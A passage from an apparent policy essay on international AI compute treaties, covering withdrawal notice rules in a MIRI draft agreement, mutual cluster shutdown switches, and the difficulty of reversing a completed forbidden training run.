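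Withdrawal needs rules as well. North Korea gave three months' notice when it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft acknowledges that a government determined to build a forbidden model could ignore this. It mentions that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, but either country seems unlikely to agree to that while its armed forces depend on AI.

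None of the proposals explains how to undo a finished training run. The MIRI draft lets the council demand the violator's chips, and the research catalog suggests restricting monitored chips to approved models, but neither measure would stop someone from running a copy of the model on a few unmonitored chips.

Most of the delays in the table were tolerable because the violators had years of work ahead or the weapons were never used. A violator could start using a model the day it was finished. The lesson about slow responses therefore applies fully to compute, and governments need to agree on their response before they discover a violation.
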